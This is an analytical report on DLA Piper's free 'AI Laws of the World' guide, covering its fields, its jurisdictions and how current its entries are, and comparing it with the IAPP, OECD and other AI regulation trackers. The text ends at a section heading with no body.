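# AI Laws of the World: DLA Piper's Guide to AI Regulation by Country

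## What the guide is and what it covers

*AI Laws of the World* is a free online guide to the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) from DLA Piper, a global law firm. The firm's lawyers and some outside firms summarize AI laws, bills and official guidance one jurisdiction at a time. A jurisdiction is a territory or body with its own law, such as a country or the European Union. The copy stored on 20 May 2026 has entries for 48 jurisdictions, and the entries share one set of headings, or fields.

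AI Laws of the World is a tracker, a publication that records laws and policies across jurisdictions and is meant to be kept up to date. Anyone compiling a tracker of AI rules has to separate binding law, which courts or regulators can enforce, from guidance and voluntary codes, which are not enforceable in themselves. The guide's US entry includes both. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal statute, gives online platforms 48 hours to delete flagged intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that duty. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers far more ground but is voluntary.

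The distinction between binding and voluntary rules is not always clear. A Texas statute, for example, gives voluntary frameworks such as NIST's some legal weight by protecting organizations that follow them. White & Case, another law firm with an AI tracker, lists the mixture of binding and non-binding rules among the difficulties that international businesses face.

### The firm and its other guides

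DLA Piper has lawyers in more than 40 countries and a dedicated AI practice. The Global Legal Post's *DLA Piper launches AI practice* reported that five partners in the United States, Britain and Canada would lead the practice when it began. Two of them, Danny Tobey and Gareth Stokes, are now global contacts for the guide, as is another partner, Jeanne Dauzier.

The firm also publishes country guides on many other subjects, some of which began in print. *DLA Piper Intelligence*, an undated account by Helios Design, the web agency that moved them online, says the change was made because printed guides were hard to maintain when legislation changed and awkward to distribute. The agency built more than 20 sites for the firm. Each has a fixed structure of questions, to which the firm's editors can add countries and topics, and readers can get the latest text as a PDF for the countries they pick.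 The AI guide follows the same pattern.

Giving such work away can benefit a law firm. Helios Design says openly that the sites help to position DLA Piper as a "thought leader", and free guides bring a firm to the notice of companies that may later pay for advice. In *About Intelligence*, which introduces the platform that hosts the guides, DLA Piper presents them as a service to clients, and it keeps some behind a login. The AI guide is open to everyone, and DLA Piper was promoting it on its home page on 3 May 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills, another global firm, also released a free AI tracker, covering 12 jurisdictions, in May 2025, as Carolino reported in *Herbert Smith Freehills releases free global AI tracker* (2025).

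The AI guide most closely resembles DLA Piper's *Data Protection Laws of the World* (2025), which the firm launched in 2012. By 2025, that guide was in its fourteenth edition and covered more than 160 jurisdictions, over three times as many as the AI guide. The two guides share their main tools, a world map shaded as a "heatmap" and a function for comparing countries. The AI guide's UK entry refers readers to the data protection guide for the safeguards that now apply to automated decisions in Britain.

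### Launch and authorship

The AI guide appeared in 2025, though the sources point to different parts of the year. The introduction to the US entry's PDF includes the phrase "2025 Q1 snapshot". DLA Piper (2025) announced the guide to in-house lawyers on 7 August. Mamo TCV Advocates, which contributed the Malta entry, described it as "recently published" and as a snapshot of the third quarter.

Lawyers probably drafted much of the text early in 2025, and the firm probably released it that summer. Even in the copy of 20 May 2026, the Slovak entry describes a consultation as expected to begin in March 2025, so someone must have written that sentence before then. The "Q1" label is weaker evidence because it also appears before law fields that the firm last modified in 2026, and so dates the introduction at most. A quieter release in the spring of 2025 remains possible.

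The August announcement credits "DLA Piper's global network of lawyers". The PDF for the United States ends with two named contacts and the PDF for China with three, all from DLA Piper. The firm presents them as people to call, and it is unclear whether they also wrote the entries. Malta is the one documented case of outside authorship, with Mamo TCV Advocates naming three of its own lawyers as contributors. There may well be others, since DLA Piper marks "relationship/cooperation firms" separately from its own offices on the platform's map.

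### The eleven fields

The PDF of the US entry has all eleven fields, which the table lists in the order of the PDF's contents list. DLA Piper last modified the entry's law field on 10 March 2026.

| Field | What it answers | The US answer |
|---|---|---|
| Law / proposed law | Which AI laws exist, and which are on the way? | One federal statute on AI-generated content, a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and 20 state and local laws |
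| Regulatory guidance / voluntary codes | What have governments issued short of legislation? | Executive orders, the White House's AI Action Plan, NIST's frameworks, and the priorities of five federal agencies |
| Appointed supervisory authority | Who oversees AI? | No central regulator; existing federal agencies and state attorneys general share the work |
| Definitions | What counts as AI in law? | One federal definition, one from Colorado, and one from Utah for generative AI |
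| Prohibited activities | Which uses does the law forbid? | No federal list; some state and city bans, such as New York City's on hiring tools without a bias audit |
| High-risk AI | Which uses carry stricter duties? | Only Colorado has such a category, for decisions in eight areas, including jobs, loans and housing |
| Controls on generative AI | Which rules apply to systems that produce text, images or sound? | FTC action against deception, and state laws such as California's duty to publish a summary of training data |
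| Enforcement / fines | What happens to those who break the rules? | It varies by agency; Utah's fines run up to USD 2,500 per incident and USD 5,000 per violation |
| User transparency | What must people learn about the AI they deal with? | No specific federal duty; Utah, for one, requires disclosure in regulated services |
| Fairness / unlawful bias | Which rules address discrimination by AI? | No specific federal law; Illinois, for one, prohibits discriminatory uses in employment |
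| Human oversight | When must a person stay involved? | No federal duty; California bars insurers from denying health coverage on an algorithm's output alone |

The guide is arranged by field, which makes it easy to compare several countries on one question but harder to look up a single law. Colorado's AI Act, for example, appears in ten of the eleven US fields, all except guidance, so a reader has to consult all ten for the guide's full coverage of the Act. An amendment to the Act could also put all ten out of date.

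The guide separates binding law from guidance only in its first two fields, and the first of these combines enacted laws with bills. Later fields mix the two. Under "Human oversight", the US entry lists NIST's voluntary framework just before Colorado's statute. Under "Prohibited activities", it includes two federal bills that Congress has not passed. One of them, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners demand records of the works used to train an AI model, but would not ban any use of AI. DLA Piper labels the status of each text, so a careful reader will not be misled, but the risk is greater when comparing countries. In the copy of 20 May 2026, the Australian "High-risk AI" field relies entirely on a government proposal paper from September 2024 and a voluntary safety standard, while the American field covers a statute.

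Even so, the fixed headings bring out real differences. According to the Chinese entry in DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World*, whose law field dates from 26 January 2026, China has no formal classification of AI by risk. Under the high-risk heading, the entry instead covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", whose providers must file records with the authorities and carry out security assessments. These duties depend on how a service can affect public opinion, while Colorado's stricter duties depend on how a system can affect one person's job, loan or home.

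### Jurisdictions and depth

The count of 48 comes from DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, in the copy of 20 May 2026. Despite its title, that copy has the law field of every jurisdiction in the guide, in alphabetical order, after a fuller Australian entry. The European Union and its 27 member states make up 28 of the entries. The other 20 are:

- in Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, Hong Kong, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand
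- in the Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile, Mexico, Peru and the United States
- in Europe outside the EU and the Middle East: Norway, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates (UAE)
- in Africa: Mauritius and Nigeria

DLA Piper advertises "40+ countries", and the guide covers 46, not counting the EU itself and Hong Kong. But more than half of the entries concern territory under one regulation, the EU AI Act, and coverage elsewhere is thin. India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and Vietnam, for example, have no entry, though all five appear in the *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

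A place can have an entry in the guide without having an AI law. In the same copy, the law fields for 13 of the 20 non-EU jurisdictions open with a statement that no specific AI law exists yet: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Hong Kong, Mauritius, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Singapore, Thailand, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Norway has only a proposal to adopt the EU AI Act in full. The UAE has no federal AI law, but one of its financial free zones has data protection rules for AI systems. The remaining five, China, Japan, Peru, South Korea and the United States, have enacted quite different kinds of rules on AI. Japan's 2025 Act is mainly a framework for national and local government. South Korea's Act puts obligations on businesses that offer generative or "high-impact" AI, and empowers a minister to inspect them and order corrections.

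The entries vary in depth as much as the laws do. The US PDF has 19 numbered pages, about 15 of which are the entry itself, and the Chinese PDF has 11, about seven of which are the entry. The law fields for Singapore and Hong Kong each contain a single sentence stating that no AI-specific law exists.

An entry can be long even if its law field is short. Australia's law field has only two sentences, one stating that the country has no AI-specific law and the other noting a privacy bill that would require organizations to disclose some automated decisions. The guidance field describes ten documents, from ethics principles of November 2019 to security advice of May 2025, and sets out in full the ten "guardrails" that the government proposed for high-risk AI. The entry lacks only two of the eleven fields, supervisory authority and enforcement, presumably because there is no AI law to supervise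 or enforce.

For the EU, DLA Piper has one text of about 340 words and prints it 28 times, once for the Union and once for each member. It covers three things:

- The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The text gives four dates, from February 2025 for the prohibited practices to August 2027 for high-risk AI in products.
- The new Product Liability Directive extends strict liability for defective products to software and AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.
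- The European Commission has proposed amendments to the AI Act, as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. They include a delay to the high-risk rules.

The member states' entries differ in their national additions to this text, and six have no addition in the law field. The copy omits the country names from those six blocks, but the alphabetical order identifies them as Austria, Belgium, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden. The entries for Ireland and the Netherlands each add only one sentence, about the Product Liability Directive. The Greek entry adds a long paragraph on a 2022 law that predates the EU AI Act and still applies. The law requires public bodies to assess the impact of their algorithms and keep registers of their AI systems. The Czech addition includes a Prague court's ruling that an AI-generated image is not a work of authorship.

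Italy's addition is longer than the shared text. It goes through Law No. 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, sector by sector. Under the law, AI may support a doctor's decision but the doctor remains responsible, employers must tell workers when they use AI, and courts may use it only as an aid. Unlike most of the other additions, Italy's ends with practical advice: businesses should continue to rely mainly on the EU AI Act, because the Italian government has yet to issue many of the detailed decrees.

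Some of this unevenness reflects the law, since Italy has passed a national AI statute and Ireland, according to the guide, has not. Some of it seems to reflect how much each contributor chose to write, or how closely anyone edited the result. In the South Korean law field, a sentence about companies whose training compute "surpasses" a threshold ends before giving the threshold. The Chinese law field dates a labelling rule to 1 September without giving the year.

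### Stated limits

Some entries state their own limits. The UAE entry, in the copy of 20 May 2026, ends its law field by saying that the guide "does not cover sectoral rules and regulations", meaning rules for one industry such as banking or health. The UK entry excludes data protection, intellectual property, human rights, equality and employment law, but notes that all of these affect how organizations may develop and use AI. The US entry's law field describes a selection of 20 state and local laws from 11 states, which it presents as the principal ones plus a few narrower examples. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which DLA Piper cites, counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025 alone.

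The entries do not follow these limits consistently. The wording in the UAE entry reads like a rule for the whole guide, yet the US entry covers sectoral matters, including medical devices, drug development and Maryland's law on health insurers. The UK entry excludes data protection but includes four paragraphs on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the rules on automated decisions. The Canadian entry also covers Quebec's privacy law and an Ontario rule on job advertisements.

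So if an entry doesn't mention a rule, that is poor evidence that no rule exists. An employer in London that screens job applicants with AI will find data protection covered in the law field of the UK entry. Equality law also applies to the screening, but the field mentions "equalities" only in a list of subjects outside its scope. A bank in Abu Dhabi would have to look elsewhere for any AI rules its own regulator has issued.

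## How current the entries are

DLA Piper does not seem to have promised to update *AI Laws of the World* on any schedule. When it announced the guide, DLA Piper (2025) invited readers to "stay informed with the latest" developments, but the introduction to the country PDFs describes a "snapshot" and gives no date for the next one. Mamo TCV Advocates called the guide a "first edition", which suggests that DLA Piper planned others. DLA Piper's data protection guide has had roughly one edition a year.

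DLA Piper has revised individual AI entries at different times, so some are much more out of date than others. It has not revised the introduction. In the copy of 20 May 2026, the latest event mentioned in the law field of the UK entry was about three months old, while the latest in the same field for Mexico was more than two years old.

That is a long time in AI regulation. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View*, a regular digest from another law firm, listed at least a dozen developments in two editions published a fortnight apart in late 2025. They included draft rules under South Korea's AI Act, an AI bill in Turkey, a national AI plan in Australia and a consultation in Singapore.

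### Dating the text

Last-modified dates are known for only two entries. DLA Piper last modified the law field for China on 26 January 2026, according to the PDF stored on 17 May, and the law field for the United States on 10 March 2026, according to the PDF stored on 14 May. Both dates appear under the law field's heading, so they may not apply to the other ten fields.

A last-modified date shows when someone changed the text, but not when someone last checked it. The latest event in the American law field is a group of state laws taking effect on 1 January 2026, about ten weeks before the recorded change. The lawyers may have reviewed the whole field in March and found nothing to add, or they may have only corrected a sentence.

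The copy of 20 May has no last-modified dates, but the events mentioned in an entry give a rough idea of its age. A passage that reports an event must have been written after it, possibly long after if nothing else happened in the meantime.

The text that all 28 EU entries share mentions the Digital Omnibus proposal, which Simmons & Simmons reported on 26 November 2025, so DLA Piper must have revised that text after the proposal came out. It did not do the same for most of the national additions. Twenty-one member states have an addition in the law field, and only those for Germany and Italy mention an event dated later than May 2025. The Polish entry, for example, has an EU summary from the winter of 2025–26 at the earliest, followed by a paragraph on a Polish draft law of October 2024.

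### An audit of the copy of 20 May 2026

The audit covers the law field of 19 entries, which are all the non-EU entries except Australia's. For each one, the table gives the latest dated event that the text presents as past.

In the last column, a law field is "overtaken" if it describes a situation that had ended by 20 May 2026, according to the law itself, a later copy of the guide or another legal publisher. "Held" means outside evidence supports the field's main statement, though not necessarily every detail. "Incomplete" means the text was true but omitted a major later development. "Open" means no outside evidence in the audit settles the question.

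| Jurisdiction | Latest event in the law field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Senate approves AI bill, 10 December 2024 | Open |
| Canada | Federal AI bill dies, January 2025 | Held |
| Chile | AI bill proposed, 7 May 2024 | Open |
| China | Comments close on draft rules for human-like AI, 25 January 2026 | Open |
| Hong Kong | None | Open |
| Japan | AI Act promulgated, 4 June 2025 | Held |
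| Mauritius | Digital strategy published, May 2025 | Open |
| Mexico | AI bill presented, 2 April 2024 | Open |
| New Zealand | None | Held |
| Nigeria | Bill for an AI institute introduced, May 2025 | Open |
| Norway | Consultation on AI bill closes, 30 September 2025 | Open |
| Peru | Draft regulation published, November 2024 | Overtaken |
| Singapore | None | Open |
| South Korea | AI Act passes, 26 December 2024 | Overtaken |
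| Thailand | Draft principles released, June 2025 | Held |
| Turkey | AI bill presented, June 2024 | Incomplete |
| UAE | None | Open |
| United Kingdom | New rules on automated decisions take effect, 5 February 2026 | Held |
| United States | Several state laws take effect, 1 January 2026 | Open |

Only three of the 19 law fields report an event from 2026. The latest event is from 2025 in six fields and from 2024 in another six, and four fields have no dated event. Two of the 19 were out of date, one was incomplete, five were still accurate, and eleven remain open.

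The overtaken and incomplete fields are all among the six whose latest event is from 2024. An old latest event is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that an entry is out of date. A bill can sit in a parliament for two years, and an old description of it will still be correct. An entry with no events can also be accurate. Massey and Ferrier (2026), in *AI Regulation*, confirmed in July 2026 that New Zealand still had no AI-specific law, which matches the guide's undated text.

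Similar evidence supports the other four entries that held up. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes Canadian regulators as relying on existing laws since the federal bill failed, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* gives the same dates for the Japanese Act as the guide. Thailand was still consulting on a draft in July 2026. An August 2026 copy of The Legal 500 describes Britain as regulating AI mainly through existing frameworks.

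Even an accurate field can contain outdated wording. The Canadian field still states that Ontario employers "will" have to disclose AI screening in job advertisements "as of January 2026", four months after the duty began.

The count of two is therefore a minimum. Because eleven fields remain open, the audit cannot give an error rate for the guide, and the result does not mean two errors in 19. The audit also covers only one field out of eleven. And since it starts from what DLA Piper wrote, it will usually miss a law that the firm left out. It found the omission for Turkey only because Simmons & Simmons listed a new bill there in November 2025, while the guide's account ends with the bill of June 2024.

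### Text that was already out of date

The clearest example of an outdated entry is South Korea's. In the copy of 20 May 2026, DLA Piper describes the country's AI Act as "expected to take effect around January 2026", but the Act had taken effect on 22 January, almost four months earlier.

The exact date had long been public. It appears at the top of the statute in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research center at Georgetown University. The guide's text mentions the parliamentary vote of 26 December 2024 but not the Act's promulgation on 21 January 2025. Someone probably drafted the passage between those two dates, or soon after, and nobody corrected it in the next sixteen months. It also refers to the "proposed regulatory framework", so a reader could easily conclude that companies had no duties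 yet.

Similarly, the guide describes the regulation under Peru's 2023 AI law as a draft, open to consultation and "subject to further changes". But CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Peru*, in a copy of 17 February 2026, already refers to the law "and its implementing Regulation". Another law firm, Morrison Foerster, lists a 2025 Supreme Decree after the law, in a copy stored on the same day as the guide's. The guide's readers would have learned of the law but not that its detailed rules were final.

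The EU entries are outside the sample, but at least one of them has the same problem. According to the guide, Slovenia has no AI legislation beyond the EU regulation, but by 21 February 2026 Morrison Foerster was listing a Slovenian act that implements the EU AI Act. The country's communications agency has most of the powers to apply the EU Act there, including oversight of compliance.

The Slovak entry is a milder case, though it reveals more about how the guide is edited. Its text seems to come from at least three different times:

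- The national addition begins with a draft AI law and the old forecast of a consultation in March 2025.
- The next paragraph covers a separate draft law on AI in public administration. It mentions that officials began evaluating the consultation on 31 May 2025, so this paragraph must be later.
- The shared EU text above both mentions the Digital Omnibus, so it dates from November 2025 or after.

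Whoever added the second paragraph did not update the forecast just above it, although the forecast's date had passed. DLA Piper later replaced or extended the shared text and again left the forecast unchanged. Lawyers seem to add news to an entry without rereading the rest.

The forecast barely affected the entry's main point, that Slovakia had only a draft. The *AI Legislative Guide* from Lex Mundi, a network of law firms, says the draft was meant to take effect on 1 January 2026. The draft evidently missed that date, because a 23 June 2026 copy of CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Slovakia* still reported no standalone AI act. Croatia's addition contains a similarly outdated plan to adopt an implementing law "in 2025".

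### Dates still ahead in May

Other parts of the copy went out of date only later. No guide can report changes before they happen, so it is fairer to judge these parts by whether the guide warned readers that a date might change.

The EU text gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for most remaining provisions of the EU AI Act, including those for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. It also notes the proposed delay and says updates are expected later in 2026. A reader in May therefore had both the legal date and a reason to check it. Amendments that the EU adopted after 20 May would make the text outdated, but not wrong as of that date.

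The text on Colorado's AI Act has no such warning. In the same copy, DLA Piper describes the Act as "scheduled to take effect on 30 June 2026", less than six weeks away. The text had last changed on 10 March, so it could not reflect anything the state's legislature did later that spring. If the Act or its effective date changed between 10 March and 20 May, the entry was already out of date in as many as ten fields, but a change after 20 May would not count. The audit does not establish whether or when such a change happened, which is partly why the American law field is marked as open.

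Even in March, there was some reason for caution. The same law field describes President Trump's December 2025 executive order, which provides for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and a review of those laws by the Secretary of Commerce. DLA Piper does not connect the order to Colorado's start date, so someone who read only the Colorado paragraph would not learn that the Act might be a target.

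The guide's Thailand entry omits a new draft act that was published too late for the May copy to include. The entry ends with draft principles that the Electronic Transactions Development Agency released in June 2025. The agency published the draft act on 2 July 2026, six weeks after the May copy of the guide, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The draft takes a risk-based approach modelled partly on the EU AI Act.

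### Entries that were well kept

Some entries have been updated much more carefully. The British law field, in the copy of 20 May 2026, covers government policy from the King's Speech of July 2024 to the blueprint for AI regulation of October 2025. It notes that a call for evidence on the proposed "AI Growth Lab" closed on 7 January 2026, and explains the rules on automated decisions that took effect on 5 February. It also records that earlier speculation about a broader AI law had come to nothing, so someone had evidently revised the argument as well as the dates.

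Its weak point is a sentence on two private members' bills, which come from individual members of Parliament and seldom become law. DLA Piper describes both as "currently progressing", which was probably too optimistic by May 2026. One bill dates from September 2024 and the other from March 2025. The Legal 500 also reports that a 2023 bill to regulate AI has not progressed, and this may be the earlier version of the March 2025 bill that the guide mentions.

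The Chinese law field covers six measures in force and one draft. The draft would require providers of human-like AI companions to warn users against excessive use and to step in when users show signs of addiction. Public comment on it closed on 25 January 2026, and DLA Piper last modified the field the next day, which is very prompt for a free guide. But the copy of 20 May was taken almost four months later, so it would not include any final version the Chinese authorities issued in that time.

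The addition on Italy was written after the national AI law took effect in October 2025. It should stay useful because DLA Piper points out the decrees still to come, so readers know which part is likely to change, as they do with the Digital Omnibus.

### What changed by October 2026

A later copy of one country page shows that DLA Piper does correct old text. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, stored on 20 October 2026, gives 22 January 2026 as the date the AI Act took effect and no longer uses the word "proposed" in the passage on the regulatory framework. The broken sentence about training compute now refers to "designated" thresholds but still gives no figure.

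Besides these repairs, the revision covers an amendment that parliament passed on 31 December 2025, which renamed the national AI committee, defined "training data" and strengthened protections for vulnerable groups in impact assessments. It also covers the Enforcement Decree, which contains the detailed rules under the Act, and changes made to that decree on 20 July 2026. The lawyers must therefore have worked on the entry between 20 July and 20 October, so the newest event in it was at most three months old when they added it.

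The new text is inconsistent and incomplete in places. The law field includes the July changes to the decree, but the fields on generative AI and human oversight cite only the version from January. In the high-risk field, a sentence about adding new areas to the "high-impact" category breaks off after the word "Enforcement".

There is no known copy of the Peruvian, Slovenian or Slovak entries from after May, so it is unclear whether DLA Piper has corrected them too. The firm corrected the South Korean entry at least six months after the Act took effect, unless it made an earlier correction between 20 May and 20 July.

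## How it compares with the IAPP, OECD and other trackers

A reader who doubted the guide's entry on Peru or South Korea in May 2026 could have looked up the country in another tracker. The IAPP, whose members work in privacy and AI governance, publishes one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes another on its AI policy website, OECD.AI. Both trackers differ from the guide in what they record, so they can only partly replace it.

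### Three designs

DLA Piper describes each jurisdiction in continuous prose under fixed fields, which suits a reader who wants a rule explained. The entries usually cite laws by name and date, and sometimes more exactly. For example, the copy of 20 May 2026 gives the case number of the Prague ruling on AI images and the page of the Australian proposal paper that lists the guardrails. That copy does not preserve hyperlinks, so it is unclear how often the entries link to the original documents.

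The IAPP also works by jurisdiction, but it uses a table with columns for AI-specific laws and policies, relevant authorities, other relevant laws (such as those on privacy and copyright), and the "wider AI context", which ranges from international declarations to data centers. Most cells contain short notes and links, with little explanation. In its January 2026 PDF, the IAPP gives Turkey's 2024 AI bill one sentence, while DLA Piper describes the bill's contents and the stage it had reached.

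The contributors to the IAPP's tracker include two of its own researchers, a former summer intern and an associate at the law firm Crowell & Moring. The IAPP warns that the tracker does not include every initiative in every jurisdiction, and asks readers to send in anything missing. It first published the tracker in September 2023, about two years before DLA Piper announced its guide. The tracker's web page is now marked for members, although the January 2026 PDF was readable without a login. The IAPP also offers training and certification in AI governance, so the tracker helps attract members much as the guide helps attract clients.

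The records in the OECD's database are much narrower. Each covers one initiative, which may be a law, a strategy, a funding program or a new public body. According to *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*, the database has over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organizations, or roughly 16 each on average. Governments submit many of the records through people or offices called national contact points, and OECD analysts add others. The database is mainly meant for these contact points and other people who work on policy, who can use it to compare their plans with those of other countries.

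| | DLA Piper | IAPP | *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compiles it | The firm's lawyers and some outside firms | Staff researchers and outside contributors | Governments and OECD analysts |
| One record | A jurisdiction, under fixed fields | A jurisdiction, in four columns | A single initiative |
| Coverage | 48 jurisdictions (May 2026) | 29 jurisdictions (January 2026) | More than 80 jurisdictions and organizations |
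| Sources | Cites laws, usually by name and date | Links for most items | A field for web addresses |
| Update dates | By field, where known | One for the whole tracker | One for each record |
| Access | Open | Marked for members | Open |
| Main readers | Businesses and their lawyers | AI governance professionals | Policymakers and researchers |

The choice of unit affects what each tracker is useful for. A company that wants to know whether it must tell customers about a chatbot will find the guide most useful, because it has a field on that question. An official who wants to see which governments have funded AI research would find little in the guide but could filter the OECD's records.

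It also affects how clearly each one separates binding law from guidance. The OECD's records have a field for this, with values such as "non-binding". The IAPP labels many items "in force" or "draft", among other things, but "in force" doesn't always mean binding. The January 2026 PDF applies it to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but also to the EU's voluntary ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and China's national AI development plan. DLA Piper's first two fields separate law from guidance more reliably.

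The OECD gives the most detail about updates. Its navigator has a record for itself under its other name, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025). A national contact point added the record on 9 July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it on 25 December. But the "initiative overview" field still contained only "To be determined", although the record has a short description elsewhere. A recent update doesn't prove that a record is complete, either here or in DLA Piper's guide.

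The IAPP's single date is harder to use because its page lists an update on 6 October 2026 without indicating which rows changed. The page still describes the version that the IAPP summarized in February 2026 as the "latest comprehensive update", so the October revision may have been partial. It could still have changed any of the rows discussed below, which come from the January PDF.

### Which places they cover

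The guide and the IAPP's tracker have 18 jurisdictions in common, counting the EU as one. The IAPP also covers eleven that were missing from the guide in May 2026: Argentina, Bangladesh, Colombia, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and Vietnam. The guide adds Mexico, Norway, Thailand and each of the EU's 27 member states.

The eleven omissions are a serious gap in a guide titled AI Laws of the World. They include India and Indonesia, two of the world's four most populous countries, and several places where governments were working on AI rules. Someone using only the guide would miss developments that the IAPP reports, including that India issued AI governance guidelines in November 2025, that Taiwan's executive had approved a draft AI law, and that Colombia had a bill with risk categories and a liability framework.

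The guide is much stronger than the IAPP tracker on the EU. The IAPP has one row for the whole Union, which names regulators in some member states but has little on national legislation. It omits Italy's AI law, in force since October 2025, and the Danish law that names the authorities responsible for the EU AI Act. DLA Piper covers both. Some of its national additions are out of date, but the IAPP has nothing comparable to most of them.

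The OECD has the widest coverage of the three. Its older database already included eight of the eleven missing jurisdictions in August 2022, all except Bangladesh, Indonesia and Taiwan. But a listing alone doesn't mean much. A country can appear because its government reported a scholarship program, and the OECD does not try to summarize a country's law as a whole. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) invites governments to report unlisted initiatives, so a missing record may only mean that nobody has submitted one.

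### Australia in the three trackers

The May 2026 copy of the guide includes the full entry only for Australia, so Australia allows the fairest comparison. The guide and the IAPP describe one Australian statute in nearly opposite ways.

In 2024, the Australian Parliament amended the country's Privacy Act to make organizations more open about automated decisions. In May 2026, DLA Piper still called the amendment a bill and explained what it would require when it "enters into force". Four months earlier, the IAPP had written that the Privacy Act "now requires" organizations to disclose when automated decisions are made.

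Both accounts are partly wrong. DLA Piper correctly treats the duty as still to come, but it describes the Act as a bill. The bill had already become law, and the IAPP links to an article by the law firm MinterEllison whose web address describes the Act as "now in effect". The IAPP is right about the Act but premature about this duty, which the Act delays by two years, to 10 December 2026. Unless Parliament has changed that date, the duty was not yet binding when either publisher described it. Neither gives the start date, which a company preparing to comply would most need.

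DLA Piper explains the duty better than the IAPP does. Organizations must set out the kinds of personal information they use and the kinds of decisions they make with substantial automation. A reader could take the IAPP's shorter wording to mean that organizations must notify people each time a computer makes a decision.

Neither tracker recorded the National AI Plan that the Australian government released in December 2025. The IAPP's PDF, dated January 2026, describes Australia as still "developing" a plan. DLA Piper's guide does not mention a plan, and the newest document in its Australian entry is from May 2025. The omission matters more in DLA Piper's guide because its "High-risk AI" field depends on the government's 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails. A reader cannot tell from the entry whether the plan kept, changed or dropped that proposal.

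The two accounts otherwise complement each other. Both cover the voluntary safety standard, the guardrails proposal and the policy on government use of AI. Only DLA Piper sets out the ten guardrails in full, and only it includes the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions and the government's model contract clauses for buying AI. Only the IAPP reports that in November 2024 a parliamentary committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk AI, and that the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, warned against over-regulation. Both would help a reader judge where Australian policy might go next.

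The two publishers also differ on what counts as an authority. The guide's Australian entry has no field for a supervisory authority, while the IAPP lists seven "relevant authorities", including the privacy and competition regulators and the national science agency, which does research rather than enforcement. Australia has authorities that can act against misuse of AI, despite the guide's missing field, but the seven on the IAPP's list are not all AI regulators.

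The OECD's navigator would give the plan and the amendment separate records, each with a status and a start year, but it is unclear whether either record exists. The evidence is better on how the OECD's previous database handled Australia, and it shows a different problem.

### The older OECD database

A study for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, examined the database as it stood on 25 August 2022, when it covered 62 governments. According to an excerpt, *Table 1*, the author and a research assistant, Emily Tyler, had to clean the data before counting anything, because some records were blank and others duplicated an initiative already listed for the same country.

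Australia had two of the duplicated pairs. One was an AI technology roadmap, listed under slightly different titles with the same description. The other was a PhD scholarship program whose titles and descriptions both differed, so only a person who read both records would have noticed the duplication. Argentina's national AI plan and a group of German research centers also appeared twice.

The study found that some records had little to do with current AI policy. One Italian initiative had a start date of 1969 because the consortium behind a supercomputing center began that year. A Portuguese program to simplify government paperwork had no apparent connection to AI. Some of the OECD's categories were also not clearly defined, and the author replaced the categories with a new set.

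The choice of categories can change the counts a great deal. The study counted 41 initiatives with words such as "trust", "responsible" or "ethical" in the title, about five percent of the total, which implies roughly 800 usable records. The OECD placed 170 under its theme of values-based principles for trustworthy AI. The study's count leaves out rules that could build trust without using the word, such as Canada's directive on automated decisions by government. The OECD included such rules because it counted every initiative that governments had reported under the theme.

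The OECD has since replaced the database that these findings describe. The 2025 redesign brought better filters, faster publication and visible update times, and the OECD planned a simpler form for contact points to submit initiatives directly. Duplicates are still possible when several people can enter the same program, but the study cannot show how common they are now. It still shows that a count of records is a poor measure of how much a country regulates AI.

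### White & Case and Digital Policy Alert

Of the other trackers, White & Case's *AI Watch* is the most similar to DLA Piper's guide. Both are free publications by global law firms for international businesses, with a separate article on each jurisdiction. A copy of *AI Watch* from 18 November 2026 lists 34 articles, five of them on international bodies such as the United Nations and the African Union. *AI Watch* covers Kazakhstan, South Africa and Switzerland, which neither DLA Piper nor the IAPP includes, and six of the eleven jurisdictions missing from the guide.

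White & Case promises to update its tracker "on a regular basis", but it too mixes old and new text. The introduction mentions that the EU amended its AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which the May copy of DLA Piper's guide described as only a proposal. Further down the same page, the one-line summary for Italy describes the country as still discussing future laws, more than a year after its AI law took effect. The summary for Canada still presents a federal bill as expected to regulate AI, although the bill died in January 2025. The full articles may be more current than these summaries.

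Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker* records dated events in legislatures, courts and governments. It groups the events under the policy change they advance, and labels each change by jurisdiction, policy area and type of business affected. Its stated scope is the G20, the EU member states and Switzerland, though it includes some records from elsewhere. It is good for finding out what happened and when, which is where the guide is weakest, but it is less suited to a reader who wants a country's rules explained in one place.

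Each Digital Policy Alert record also covers less than an OECD record. When Colombia's government reintroduced an AI bill on 28 July 2025, Digital Policy Alert created at least six records for it, covering testing, design, banned systems, worker protection, tax benefits and the supervising authority. If DLA Piper's guide covered Colombia, it would describe the same bill in a paragraph or two of one entry. Comparing totals across these trackers would therefore be meaningless.

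### Why agreement is weak evidence

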